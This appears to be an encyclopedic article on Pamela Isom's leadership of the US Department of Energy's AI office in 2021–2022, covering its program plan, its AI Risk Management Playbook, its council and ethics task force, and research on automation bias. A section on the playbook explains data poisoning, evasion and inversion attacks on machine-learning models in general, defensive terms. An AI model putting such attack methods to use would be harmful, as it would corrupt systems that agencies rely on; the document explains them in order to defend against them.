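# Pamela Isom and Responsible AI at the US Department of Energy's AI Office, 2021–2022

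## The office Isom took over and the 2021 program plan

Pamela Isom is an American technology executive who ran the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO) of the US Department of Energy (DOE) in 2021 and 2022. AITO was a small headquarters office that coordinated the department's work on AI. Under Isom, it listed "responsible and trustworthy AI" first among its goals, a phrase that covers AI that is lawful, accurate, secure, fair, monitored and answerable to people. Its staff wrote the AI Risk Management Playbook, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures, and helped set up a council of senior officials and a task force on ethics.

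DOE does more than energy research. It requested $46.2 billion for fiscal year 2022, and the largest share, $19.7 billion, was for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the DOE agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *FY 2022 Budget in Brief* (2021) also lists $8.0 billion for applied energy programs, $7.6 billion for cleaning up old weapons sites and $7.4 billion for basic science. Much of the research happens at 17 national laboratories, including Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore, which house some of the world's fastest supercomputers. AI at DOE can therefore include software for finding undeclared nuclear facilities or for spotting worn parts in a coal plant.

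### The office before Isom

Rick Perry, then Secretary of Energy, created AITO on 5 September 2019 as a "coordinating hub" for all this work. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Perry Stands Up Office for Artificial Intelligence and Technology* (2019) gives President Trump's call for a national AI strategy as the reason. Two months later, Perry told a federal commission on AI and national security that America was in "an epic race for AI supremacy" with China and Russia, and that AITO would turn DOE into "a world-leading AI enterprise". The text of the speech, in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Perry Addresses the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), discusses the Manhattan Project at length but does not mention bias or fairness in AI systems.

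The first director, Cheryl Ingstad, took office on 4 February 2020. She had led work to commercialize machine-learning research at the manufacturer 3M and, before that, had worked at the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the Department of Energy's *Cheryl Ingstad Sworn in as Director* (2020). She stayed about a year. In a farewell letter in the December 2020 newsletter of the Department of Energy (2020), she said the office's achievements included securing steady funding from Congress and formal authority from the secretary to coordinate AI across the department. The office had spent much of the year on two urgent projects, a partnership on COVID-19 data and the First Five Consortium, which was to build AI tools for emergency responders. Ingstad also mentioned progress on adversarial AI, the techniques people use to deceive, degrade or extract information from machine-learning models.

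Her office's most durable product was probably the AI Exchange (AIX), an internal database of DOE's AI projects. By March 2020 it held summaries of more than 300 projects. It was meant to expose duplicated work, give researchers people to contact, and let headquarters see whether projects served the department's aims.

Outside advisers thought DOE needed far more than that. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board had formed a working group on AI in October 2019 under Samantha Ravich, a national security specialist, and Thomas Rosenbaum, president of the California Institute of Technology. The group reported three findings on 10 August 2020.

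1. DOE had no system for capturing and sharing AI data, models, algorithms, results and lessons, so every project started from scratch. Researchers told the group that they had been forced to become AI experts just to get on with their chemistry or physics.
2. The department was neglecting the security of AI, to a degree that "threatens our entire national security apparatus".
3. People who wanted to make a career of AI at DOE or its laboratories had no clear path for doing so. The group expected talent to be hard to recruit and "impossible to retain".

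The group had visited only four of the 17 laboratories, a weak basis for the sweeping language of its second finding. It could point to a parallel case at the Pentagon, whose inspector general had just found that the military's AI center and its contractors had failed to put in place security controls to protect AI data. The first finding is compatible with the existence of the AI Exchange, since a paragraph about a project is of little use to a scientist who needs its training data.

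The group also wrote that DOE lacked a coordinated AI strategy with an "institutional home" able to carry it out, although AITO was already eleven months old and its founders had meant it to be roughly that home. The group proposed a new "DOE-wide AI Capability" with lasting leadership and long-term funding. It would keep an accurate record of AI projects, build a central data repository, spread good security practice and set up career paths.

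### Isom's career and tenure

Isom's background was in information technology rather than AI research or ethics. She had been a technology architect at IBM and a cloud strategy leader at Dell, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In 2015 she joined the US Patent and Trademark Office, where, according to her official Department of Energy (DOE) biography, she directed the office that designs and builds the systems for handling patents and trademarks. From July 2018 she was a deputy chief information officer at DOE, in charge of architecture, engineering, technology and innovation.

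Isom became acting director of AITO in April 2021. The Department of Energy's notice of her permanent appointment, *Welcome Mrs. Pamela K. Isom as the new Director* (2021), is dated 2 August 2021. A department spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk that she stepped down on 9 September 2022, so accounts that extend her tenure into 2023 are wrong. She led the office for about 17 months in all.

### The program plan

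Isom set out her plans for the office in a short document, the Department of Energy's *FY21/22 Program Plan and FY23 Forecast* (2021). She signed it on 6 July 2021, while still acting director. Version 1.0 is dated 31 August and followed comments from DOE's program offices (the divisions that run its energy, science and weapons work) and from the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinated federal AI policy from the White House. The plan covers July 2021 to the end of September 2022, three weeks after Isom's last day.

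The plan opens with a vision of making DOE the government's "lead agency in the civilian use of AI". It then sets five goals, the first of which is "Responsible and Trustworthy AI/ML" (ML is machine learning). Under this goal, Isom committed the office to promoting risk management and "ethical and responsible AI policies and practices", and listed four activities.

One was to improve the AI Exchange. The stated purpose was to align DOE's AI investments, which has little to do with ethics, but the work is linked to ethics through Executive Order 13960, which President Trump had signed in December 2020. The order set nine principles for federal agencies' use of AI and required each agency to list its AI uses. Such a list matters for ethics because nobody can check whether a system is fair or secure without first knowing that it exists. The Department of Energy's *FY 2023 Congressional Budget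 Justification* (2022) lists AITO's tracking of projects as a duty under the order (with the number misprinted as 13970).

The office would also publish the AI Risk Management Playbook for DOE and other agencies. It would run competitions to draw attention to trustworthy AI and would publish the results.

The remaining activity, planned more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, was to write guidelines for protecting conversational AI from adversarial attacks. Isom's team had already analyzed the risks of conversational AI in fiscal 2021, and the later budget request listed DOE's loan office as one place where the technology might be useful.

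None of the four has its own deadline or gives AITO the power to stop a project. The office would promote, publish and advise, and the program offices would keep making their own decisions. The word "fairness" does not appear under Goal 1, and equity is mentioned under Goal 2 as one of the missions to which DOE might apply its AI investments.

Goal 2 was a department-wide AI strategy that was to start with a survey of what DOE had and what it planned, then set investment priorities. The strategy was also to address how to use AI on problems with very little data, such as explosives and nuclear work. One of three priority areas was "trusted AI" for critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, so Goal 2 partly overlapped with Goal 1.

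Goal 3 was an AI council whose members could make decisions on behalf of their program offices and act as "AI translators" between managers and technical staff. Goal 4 was a framework for partnerships at home and with allies abroad, such as the G-7 countries. By that summer the office had begun talks or joint work with India, the Netherlands and two US science agencies.

Goal 5 was training. Isom wanted a workforce able to build responsible AI or buy it sensibly. She also wanted to reach regions and groups with little access to AI education or jobs.

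The plan does not mention the advisory board, but it touches on all three of the board's complaints. The AI Exchange and the Goal 2 survey relate to the lack of shared knowledge, and the chatbot guidelines and the playbook relate to the neglect of security. Training only partly addresses the complaint about careers, because courses do not provide a career path. Isom's plan includes nothing like the central store of data and models that the board had strongly emphasized.

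### How much of the language was new

The office's statements of purpose are a fair test of whether Isom's tenure was a turn toward responsible AI, because each director inherited the last one's wording and chose what to change. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* web page, as it stood in January 2021, gives the version from just before Isom's time. A later version comes from The Business of Government's interview *Insights from Pamela Isom*, published on 12 April 2022.

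| Date | Aim for DOE | Words about trust |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019, Perry's speech | "a world-leading AI enterprise" | none |
| January 2021, web page | "lead agency in the civilian use" of AI | none |
| Summer 2021, program plan | "lead agency in the civilian use" of AI | "advice on trustworthy AI/ML strategies" |
| April 2022, interview | "a world leading AI enterprise" | "adoption of responsible and trustworthy AI" |

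The office always aimed to lead, and Isom kept its January 2021 vision almost word for word. In the mission statement, she kept the promises to accelerate AI, scale it across the department and expand partnerships, but replaced "synchronize" with the more managerial "strategic portfolio alignment". She added advocacy for the program offices, international partnerships, policy, and the clause about trustworthy strategies, which at that point was one of several items of advice.

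By the following April, the phrase had become part of the office's main purpose, which was now to speed up the research, development and adoption of "responsible and trustworthy AI" rather than just AI. "I like to emphasize the responsible and trustworthy aspect", Isom told The Business of Government. The rest of the statement of purpose predated her tenure, including "world leading AI enterprise", Perry's phrase from 2019, which had been out of use for a time. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Technology* (2022), a catalogue entry from September, describes the office's job as coordinating "responsible and trustworthy" AI governance and capabilities, and no longer mentions acceleration.

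The ideas were not new to the office, though the priority they received in 2021 was. In March 2020, under Ingstad, AITO gave the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board a description of DOE's AI work. It argued that because failures in nuclear security or the power grid have such serious consequences, there was a need for AI "proven to be unbiased and reliable", which industry was not widely pursuing. It also listed ethics, bias in data and models, privacy and adversarial AI as areas in which DOE had not yet invested deeply. Executive Order 13960 would have obliged any director in 2021 to take up the subject, though not to put it first.

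### Other work, staff and money

Most of the office's work in these months was not specifically about ethics. It trained DOE managers and practitioners in AI, collected success stories from the laboratories, took part in briefings on hostile uses of AI, and sat on interagency groups, including one on veterans' mental health. The First Five Consortium had produced a system for predicting wildfires.

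AITO was a partner in the department's largest AI planning exercise, a series of workshops called AI@DOE. DOE's Office of Science, its nuclear security agency and its applied energy offices held the workshops between December 2021 and February 2022 to work out the department's AI research needs for the next decade. The Department of Energy's *AI@DOE Interim Executive Report* (2022) groups those needs under four challenges: scientific discovery, high-consequence decisions, quick response to national and global problems, and care for the environment and critical infrastructure. The second challenge is closest to Isom's first goal, since it concerns AI that supports such decisions "while managing risk".

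AITO did its part of this work with four full-time positions. The Department of Energy (2020) asked Congress for $4.9 million for the office for fiscal 2021, and Congress provided $2.5 million. Funding fell to $1.0 million in fiscal 2022, the main year of Isom's plan (Department of Energy, *Summary by Organization*, 2022). DOE received $44.9 billion in total that year, so AITO's share was about one dollar in 45,000.

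The advisory board had called the resources committed to an undertaking its "litmus test", and by that test DOE was not taking its AI office very seriously, although it requested $2.6 million for fiscal 2023. It proposed to cut the office's travel budget from $100,000 to $10,000 and nearly double contractor spending, to $390,000, partly to support the new council and the work on trustworthy AI. "The budget appears better in 2023", Isom said in the April interview, and she hoped the upward trend would continue.

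## The AI Risk Management Playbook

Isom's office wrote the AI Risk Management Playbook so that DOE project teams could look up what might go wrong with an AI system and what to do about it. Each entry in the searchable catalogue named a risk, explained it in a few sentences and listed mitigations, meaning steps that make the harm less likely or less serious. Users could filter the entries by project stage, type of risk or the principles of Executive Order 13960, and could search by keyword or project role.

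*Cybersecurity Awareness*, a short set of Department of Energy slides from October 2021, includes an early description of the playbook. It then contained more than 100 risks and was open only to DOE users. The office's first goal included ethics, but in these slides the office introduced the playbook mainly as a defense against attacks on AI.

### Attacks on AI and the five stages

The office distinguished adversarial AI, meaning attacks on machine-learning models, from conventional hacking, which exploits human errors or omissions in code. Machine learning has weaknesses that come from its algorithms and their reliance on data, so an AI system can be vulnerable even if its programmers made no mistakes.

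Knowing how people build a model helps show where an attacker can get in. Developers give a learning algorithm training data, usually labeled with the right answer for each example. The algorithm produces a model, which then labels new data.

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns to make errors. For example, someone might add records of break-ins, labeled as normal traffic, to the training data for an intrusion detector, which would then miss similar break-ins. Evasion, which the office listed without explaining, usually means altering the inputs to a model in use rather than the model itself. Changes to a photograph that no person would notice can make a model misclassify it. In an inversion attack, the attacker queries a trained model and uses its outputs to infer information about the training data. This could expose a laboratory's sensitive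 data even if nobody copied its files.

The office divided the life of an AI system into five stages and listed security questions for each.

| Stage | Aim | Questions for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Secure the hardware and software | Who made the processors? Where does the firmware (the software built into the hardware) come from? Could someone compromise the equipment? |
| Data acquisition | Establish a chain of custody | Did the project buy the data? Who compiled and labeled it? Did anyone sanitize and encrypt it? |
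| Model development | Secure training and testing | Who trained the model? Could someone subvert the training? Where did the test data come from? |
| Model deployment | Put the system into use securely | Does the team know what it has deployed, and does it protect it? Does anyone watch for anomalies? |
| Predictions | Monitor the output | Are the outputs accurate, reliable and unbiased? Who has access? Could an attacker learn secrets by probing them? |

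Most of these are questions about origins and access, which suits the threat of poisoning. Only one of the 14 mentions bias. The list also starts rather late, with the purchase of hardware, after someone has decided that AI is the right tool.

Isom gave The Business of Government a slightly different version in April 2022, with four areas: supply chain, data acquisition, deployment and monitoring. She put more weight on monitoring, saying that teams should keep measuring a system's performance against its intended purpose. The playbook also covered "edge" devices, such as drones, that process data where they collect it. Emergency responders use such devices because they cannot wait for a distant data center to process the data.

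### Isom's two arguments about security

At a webinar on 9 March 2022, Isom explained why monitoring mattered so much to her. Models "can be distorted from the original intent", she said, and "we may not even know that" because they are already deployed. Her remedy was to "stay close to the models after they are deployed". The remarks, reported by MeriTalk, did not include an example from DOE, but the reasoning is sound. A team tests a model thoroughly before release and then moves on to other work, while the model keeps producing answers that look much like the old ones.

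Isom also argued that agencies should use more AI to defend themselves. In a talk on 18 October 2021 that MeriTalk covered, she said that "we do not use AI enough" for cybersecurity, while adversaries do. AI can watch a network continuously, works much faster than a human team and can pick out activity that people often miss. Isom connected this to President Biden's May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity. Federal agencies were then moving to "zero trust" networks, which check every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. She expected AI to be a necessary part of these networks.

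The two arguments are in tension, because an agency that relies on AI to detect intruders also gives them a new target. A poisoned detector may be worse than none, because its operators will assume they are safe when it raises no alarm. Isom's case for AI in cyber defense therefore depends on the monitoring she called for in March.

### What the entries contain

*Scientific Artifacts*, a web page from DOE's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has a table of 112 AI risks with definitions and mitigations. The table is probably an early or partial copy of the playbook. The page lists no source, but one entry refers users to "the AIRMP", the playbook's initials, and others cite DOE's privacy order. Six entries repeat earlier ones under a new heading, which leaves 106 distinct risks and is consistent with the "100+" in the October slides.

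The first 80 entries are "model risks". They cover a project from the choice of problem through data, training and testing to monitoring after release, so they start earlier than the five stages on the slides. The first entry, "Business Problem Mismatch", includes advice to find out whether AI is "the most effective way to address the problem". The remaining entries concern software, computing infrastructure, staff and management.

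The entry closest to Isom's March warning is "Cybersecurity Malfunction". According to its definition, attackers can manipulate AI systems through limitations in the algorithms "that currently cannot be fixed". Because these systems make decisions with little human involvement, a compromise "can go undetected for a while", and administrators may dismiss the signs as a glitch. The mitigations include a support group that understands AI-specific attacks, plans for responding to them, and a compliance program modeled on the one for card payments. The entry also includes a suggestion to use AI to detect attacks early, which Isom also argued for.

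Much of the table reads as if it was adapted from guidance for banks. The most common mitigation is to add the issue to "model risk management", the standard banking term for controls on models that inform decisions. Several entries warn of lost revenue. One recommends "reject inference", a credit-scoring technique for estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid their loans. DOE does have a loan office, and bad training data causes problems in any field, but no entry in this version covers nuclear security or the power grid, which AITO had singled out in 2020 as the areas where failures would be most serious.

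A few entries come from government work. One reminds teams to make sure that the government also has the right to use any outside data a national laboratory acquires for a project. Others recommend particular products, including free Microsoft toolkits for checking a model's fairness and explaining its outputs.

### A project that misses its target

Isom gave the example of a project whose results are 80% accurate when the team wanted 90%. "Something is wrong there", she said in October 2021, according to Desmond's article *Advance Trustworthy AI and ML, and Identify Best Practices for Scaling AI* in the trade publication AI Trends. She said the playbook would help the team examine such problems and decide what to consider as it designed the project. She did not describe the steps, but readers can reconstruct them from the Oak Ridge entries.

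If the software looks for worn parts in photographs from a coal plant, for example, the team could filter for the principle of accuracy, then narrow the results by stage.

A first step might be to question the target. Under "Missing Business Drivers", the playbook advises defining success as a "metric to beat" and asking whether the result justifies the effort. If human inspectors judge 70% of parts correctly, an AI system that reaches 80% is already an improvement, and the 90% target may have been arbitrary. If the inspectors reach 95%, even 90% is too low.

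If the target is sound, the next step is to check the data. "Training and Testing Data Set Risks" includes a check that the data used to build the model match the data it will process in practice. If a team trained its model on clean, well-lit pictures and then tested it on images from dusty cameras, that mismatch may explain the ten-point shortfall.

Another entry, "Overfitting and Underfitting", covers two opposite faults. An overfitted model matches its training examples too closely, so it might score 99% on those and 80% on new ones. An underfitted model is too simple to capture the pattern and might score about 80% on both. The entry's mitigations are to write standards, make developers aware of the problem and keep assessing it. It does not give the technical remedies, which are roughly a simpler model or more data for overfitting and a more complex model for underfitting. An experienced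 data scientist would already know these, and the entry would at least help a manager know what to ask.

"Imbalanced Data Set" raises the possibility that the model's accuracy is misleading. If 80% of the photographed parts are sound, a model that labels every part "sound" will be 80% accurate without finding a single worn one. The entry recommends balancing the classes before building the model. But the team's real mistake here was relying on accuracy at all, and the table also advises choosing several performance measures in advance, which would have exposed the problem sooner.

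For a model already in use, the mitigations under "Fallback Procedures Risks" include "real-time circuit breakers", performance limits that show when the model is no longer working as intended, and an older model kept in reserve to take over.

The catalogue is good for widening the search in this way, but it does not rank the possible causes or provide a way to decide whether 80% is good enough to deploy. Its closest thing to a rule is a five-point risk scale in the entry on issue logs, where a 5 means shutting the system down, but the team still has to decide which number to assign its model.

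### The nine principles

The playbook groups its risks under the nine principles of Executive Order 13960. Stanford Law School's *Prioritizing AI Risk Analysis through DOE’s AI Risk Management Playbook*, a post about the public version, gives the number of risks under each principle, and these numbers add up to 138.

| Principle | Risks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, reliable and effective | 46 | 33% |
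| Safe, secure and resilient | 25 | 18% |
| Lawful and respectful of the nation's values | 15 | 11% |
| Accountable | 14 | 10% |
| Purposeful and performance-driven | 11 | 8% |
| Regularly monitored | 8 | 6% |
| Responsible and traceable | 8 | 6% |
| Understandable | 6 | 4% |
| Transparent | 5 | 4% |

Accuracy and security together account for 71 of the 138 risks, or 51%. Five fall under transparency, which in the order means disclosing an agency's use of AI to Congress, the public and others concerned. Stanford Law School takes the distribution as evidence of "how the DOE thinks about AI risks", though it acknowledges that a principle with few risks is not necessarily less important. It suggests lawyers could use the counts to decide what to examine first in deals involving AI.

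Entry counts are an unreliable measure of importance, because the number of entries under a principle depends partly on how finely the playbook divides the subject. In the Oak Ridge table, three entries cover the risk of losing information when one team hands work to another. "Black Box AI", about systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, is a single entry with nine mitigations (one of them printed twice), so counting entries makes hand-offs look three times as important as opacity.

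The counts also don't show how likely a risk is or how much damage it would do. They add up to the total, so each risk apparently counts toward only one principle, although an opaque model is a problem for both accountability and understanding. Monitoring has only eight risks, but Isom brought it up in nearly every public discussion of the playbook.

A DOE engineer worried about a model's accuracy had 46 entries to consult, while an official wondering what to disclose about the same model had five. This difference fits a tool written more for project teams than for the public.

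### From internal tool to public release

In October 2021 Isom said DOE was working with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on the external version of the playbook promised in her program plan, and would share it with other agencies "soon". In March 2022 she told the webinar that it was "due to release in FY2023", which would begin that October.

DOE then released the playbook early. It announced the public version on 15 August 2022, according to *DOE Unveils Playbook for Building Risk Management Into AI Use, Development* (Cooper, 2022). Isom, who had less than four weeks left in the job, said her staff were planning a further release and would hold town halls to collect comments.

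Three days after DOE's announcement, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the second draft of its own AI Risk Management Framework. Edwards (2022) reported the call for comments on 19 August in *NIST Solicits Comments on Draft AI Risk Management Framework, Playbook*. DOE had published first only in a narrow sense, since NIST had released an initial draft that spring.

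Isom named NIST as a partner, along with the Department of Defense, NASA and the National AI Initiative Office, and said in March that NIST "will be integrating aspects of the playbook" into its framework. It is unclear how much of the playbook NIST used. In its January 2023 notice releasing version 1.0, NIST credited 18 months of close collaboration with the public and private sectors but did not mention DOE. On the same day, NIST released its own companion guide, the AI RMF Playbook, which has almost the same name as DOE's tool but is a separate document.

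### A catalogue beside a framework

Congress had directed NIST to write the framework, and its use is voluntary. NIST organized it around four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern means setting up the policies and responsibilities for handling AI risk across an organization. Map means working out what a system is for, where people will use it and what could go wrong. Measure means assessing and tracking those risks, and Manage means deciding which to deal with first and acting on them.

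For the coal-plant model, a team using DOE's playbook would look up low accuracy and find things to check. A team following NIST's framework should already have recorded the model's purpose and assessed its performance. Under the framework's *Manage* function, somebody then has to determine whether the system achieves its purpose and whether "its development or deployment should proceed". The playbook has no equivalent step in which a team weighs all its findings and decides whether to proceed.

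NIST's first draft described its framework as "not a checklist nor a compliance mechanism to be used in isolation", according to a chart by BSA, a software industry group. A busy team could easily treat the playbook's catalogue of 138 risks as a checklist, ticking off entries without asking whether it has found the risks that matter most. But the catalogue is more useful than a framework when an engineer knows what they are responsible for but not what to try next. An organization could sensibly use the framework to structure its work and the playbook as a source of ideas.

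Isom said at the release that her office had worked with NIST and others to complement "existing playbooks and frameworks and not replace them".

Researchers at Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, were less satisfied with the playbook. In *QB4AIRA*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2023) credited it with "extensive guidance" on identifying and mitigating risks but wrote that it "lacks integration with diverse standards, frameworks, and related resources". They repeated the criticism almost word for word in *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024). Both papers presented the researchers' own bank of questions for assessing AI risk, which they said would fill the gap they found in DOE's tool. The 2024 paper drew its questions from five sources, which did not include DOE's playbook: NIST's framework, Microsoft's impact assessment guide,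 and government tools from the European Union, Canada and New South Wales.

Neither paper gives an example of a missing link, and the complaint is too strong if taken literally, because users could filter the playbook by the principles of a presidential order. The Oak Ridge entries also mention European and Californian privacy law, security standards for vendors, and Bank of England questions for testing whether a model is explainable. But these references are scattered, and a user who had to meet a particular standard could not look up one of its requirements and find the matching risks. It is fair to call that a lack of integration.

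Isom's statement and the criticism are compatible, since a tool can complement a framework and still leave users to work out the connections. DOE could not have matched its entries to the final NIST framework in August 2022, five months before it existed. But Isom had said in October 2021 that the department planned to align the playbook with NIST's principles, and if Lee and colleagues were right, it had not fully done so by 2023.

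## The AI council, the ethics task force and Isom's case for ethical AI

DOE's AI Risk Management Playbook gave project teams non-binding advice. By the end of April 2022 the department had also set up two bodies that could, in principle, turn such advice into policy. The AI Advancement Council, made up of five senior officials, was to set priorities for AI and oversee its use. The Responsible and Trustworthy AI Task Force drew members from across the department and was to propose principles and practices to the council.

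### The AI Advancement Council

David Turk, the deputy secretary of energy, approved the charter of the five-member council. According to the news site OpenGov Asia, the council would coordinate DOE's work on AI, set priorities for it, and oversee its governance, innovation and ethics. It would also advise Isom's office, AITO, on AI strategies and how to carry them out.

| Member | Role on the council |
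|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Science and Innovation | Co-chair |
| Under Secretary for Nuclear Security | Co-chair |
| Director of AITO (Isom) | Executive secretariat |
| General Counsel | Member |
| Director of Intelligence and Counterintelligence | Member |

The two under secretaries were in charge of the council. Isom had a seat and ran the secretariat, which usually means preparing agendas and papers. A September 2022 summary listed in *AI Advancement Council (AIAC)*, the trade outlet FedScoop's page of articles on the subject, wrongly said that she "led" the council. The council's remit was DOE's own AI, though one report wrongly described it as overseeing AI at other federal agencies.

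Isom originally wanted a much broader group. In the Department of Energy's 2021 program plan, she proposed a council representing "all Departmental elements with AI equities", meaning every part of the department with a stake in AI. It would also have dealt with outside bodies such as the National AI Initiative Office and the White House's interagency committee on AI.

The council that DOE actually created left out several offices with an obvious stake in its work. DOE's third under secretary, who was responsible for infrastructure, was not a member, and neither were the chief information officer, the national laboratories or the office that handles cybersecurity for the energy sector. DOE's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, later named those last three among the parts of DOE that would have to contribute for the department to lead in AI.

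The Office of Economic Impact and Diversity was also missing from the council. It was DOE's central coordinator on equity and justice, two main subjects of Isom's case for ethical AI, and its $20 million budget for fiscal 2022 was 20 times AITO's, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2024 Congressional Justification* (2023). DOE may have intended a larger AI Program Committee, which sat below the council, to represent the other offices.

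The smaller council did have an advantage in that its co-chairs ran much of the department, including its basic science and nuclear weapons work, and could instruct their own offices to follow an AI policy. AITO could only advise, and a large committee of representatives might have struggled to agree. Public descriptions of the council do not mention a power to approve or stop individual projects, but the co-chairs hardly needed one for projects in their own offices.

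FedScoop reported on 29 April 2022 that the council planned to hold its first meeting in June, but it is unclear whether it did. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2022), published that November, lists the council's creation as a sign of progress but mentions no meeting or decision. This is only weak evidence that the council did not meet, since the inspector general was reviewing the whole department and had no particular reason to record a committee's meetings. The office's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2023) does not mention the council in its account of DOE's progress on AI.

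It is also hard to tell how much time the council would have spent on ethics. In 2022 the inspector general described the council's purpose as coordinating research priorities and making good use of investments, and did not mention ethics. There was plenty to coordinate. The inspector general called DOE's spending on AI research "largely fragmented", because AI projects competed with other work for the same money, and some of the benefits to AI came as by-products of projects on cybersecurity or supercomputers.

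The inspector general called AITO DOE's "responsible AI Official" under Executive Order 13960. In that role, the office guided the department toward compliance, which could include retiring AI systems if necessary. A council led by two under secretaries would have been a useful ally if a program office refused to give up a system.

### The task force and independent testing

AITO was small, but it ran the council and the task force through separate teams. The team that handled strategy and partnerships administered the council. The team that reviewed DOE's AI investments set up the task force, ran workshops on responsible AI and produced toolkits for reducing risk.

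Isom told The Business of Government in April 2022 that participation in the task force was "fantastic", with people from across the department, and that this had surprised her a little. She also said she would like to see more talent at DOE in responsible and trustworthy AI. She wanted to introduce working practices to guide staff as they managed, built and operated AI systems.

Isom's predecessor, Cheryl Ingstad, had said that DOE would write its own ethical principles for developing, deploying and sharing AI, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department will draft its own ethical AI principles*. Her staff were looking at the principles of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies for ideas. In November 2022, after Ingstad and Isom had both left, the inspector general reported that DOE itself still counted "the ethical framework needed to support Department researchers" among the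 gaps in its AI work.

The task force's most specific assignment was to work out how DOE could set up permanent teams for independent verification and validation. In this process, people outside the development team check whether a system meets its specification (verification) and whether it suits its purpose (validation). A model for finding worn parts in a coal plant might pass verification by reaching its target accuracy on the test photographs, but fail validation because it misses the cracks that cause accidents.

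Outsiders are useful in testing because developers tend to test for problems they have already thought of. Developers also have deadlines to meet and a reason to hope the system passes.

Accounts differ on how far the plan had progressed. MeriTalk's *DoE Training Policies Prioritize Moral Compass in AI Work* describes the verification teams as part of procedures that DOE "has established" for finding and reducing bias. Isom was more tentative in April, saying that the task force "is going to be looking at how we institutionalize" such teams. Her wording suggests that a permanent, department-wide system was still only planned, though some teams may already have existed.

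According to both accounts, DOE was still developing tools to "audit and certify" AI systems as responsible and trustworthy. Certification would have gone well beyond the playbook. DOE would have needed a standard that a system could fail, such as a maximum difference in error rates between two groups of people, and someone with the authority to refuse a certificate. Isom described neither in the interview.

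This work seems to have produced little that the public could use. The council's members and duties are known from its charter, but there is no sign that DOE published principles from the task force, results from the verification teams or a tool for certifying AI. The playbook remained the office's main public product on responsible AI.

Money was one obvious obstacle. Isom had hoped for a larger budget in fiscal 2023, but Congress kept AITO at $1.0 million.

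### Isom's argument for ethical AI

In the April interview, Isom said that AI "doesn't have awareness of itself" and can separate right from wrong only by using data that people have labeled "right" and "wrong". In her view, the only moral compass is therefore that of the developer, together with "interdisciplinary teams and data".

The claim about labels fits the kind of machine learning that was most common in government at the time, but it confuses two meanings of "right", correct and fair. A label usually records a correct answer, such as whether a part is worn, and people can use a model unfairly even when its answers are correct. Some AI systems also learn without such labels, for instance by predicting the next word in a text or from rewards. People still choose the text, the rewards and the uses, so Isom's conclusion holds, and an agency cannot excuse an unfair decision by blaming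 the software.

Isom then argued that ethical AI "can save lives", while unethical AI can erode public trust and slow AI adoption. This was a shrewd argument in an office whose mission was to speed up adoption, because it gave managers with no special interest in ethics a reason to care.

The argument about trust is also the weakest part of her case. An unfair system costs an agency trust only if people find out about it, and a family whose street is last in line for a power upgrade may never learn that a model was the reason. The harm to the family is a better reason to fix the model than the harm to DOE's reputation. Isom clearly thought so too, at least at times. She spoke of her "passion for equity" and said that an office hoping to lead the world in AI had to consider its "humanitarian impacts".

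She therefore concluded that the data must properly represent the communities a system will affect, and that a diverse group of people must either check the results or take part from the start. She called this keeping a "human in the loop" and described it as "one of the best ways to prevent bias".

Isom's example was energy, where she wanted AI to "fuel distributed energy fairness and not widen equity gaps". Distributed energy usually means small power sources close to their users, such as rooftop solar panels. She did not explain how AI might widen the gaps, but examples are easy to imagine.

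Suppose a utility is deciding where to strengthen its power lines so that more homes can install solar panels. It trains a model on past installations in two neighborhoods of 1,000 homes each. In the richer one, 100 homes have panels, and in the poorer one, 10 do. The model predicts ten times as much demand in the richer neighborhood, so the utility upgrades the lines there first. Homes there can then add panels more easily, which makes the next year's data even more lopsided.

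More representative data would not solve this problem, because the data already cover every home in both neighborhoods. The mistake was to predict past demand when the aim was to share the benefits fairly. If the utility ranked neighborhoods by the share of income that households spend on energy, the poorer one might well come first, and the same technology would help narrow the gap.

The example supports the other half of Isom's advice. Someone who knew the poorer neighborhood might point out that many residents rent their homes or cannot afford the upfront cost, so few panels do not mean little interest. But this person would need to be involved when the utility decided what to predict. Once the model was producing a ranked list, a reviewer would see numbers that were accurate and looked reasonable.

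### How well people catch a model's mistakes

Isom treated early involvement and later checking as alternative ways to put a human in the loop. Research on human oversight supports later checking much less than early involvement. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to supervise government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. The policies can also make matters worse by giving agencies a false sense of security about flawed systems and letting them shift blame to the employees supervising the algorithms.

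Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the problem in medicine in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Expertise helped, but the most experienced group still fell from 82% to 46%.

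Training does not seem to remove automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. This is awkward for DOE because Isom told MeriTalk that the department was making sure its workforce was "educated and certified on AI ethics".

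The evidence does not refute Isom's proposal, because both experiments tested doctors judging one patient at a time, whereas she wanted people with different perspectives to look for bias. A varied group might notice things that an individual would miss. But bias is often harder to see than a wrong diagnosis. A reviewer who reads a single rejected loan application usually cannot tell whether the model rejects similar applicants from another town less often. That requires a statistical comparison of hundreds or thousands of decisions.

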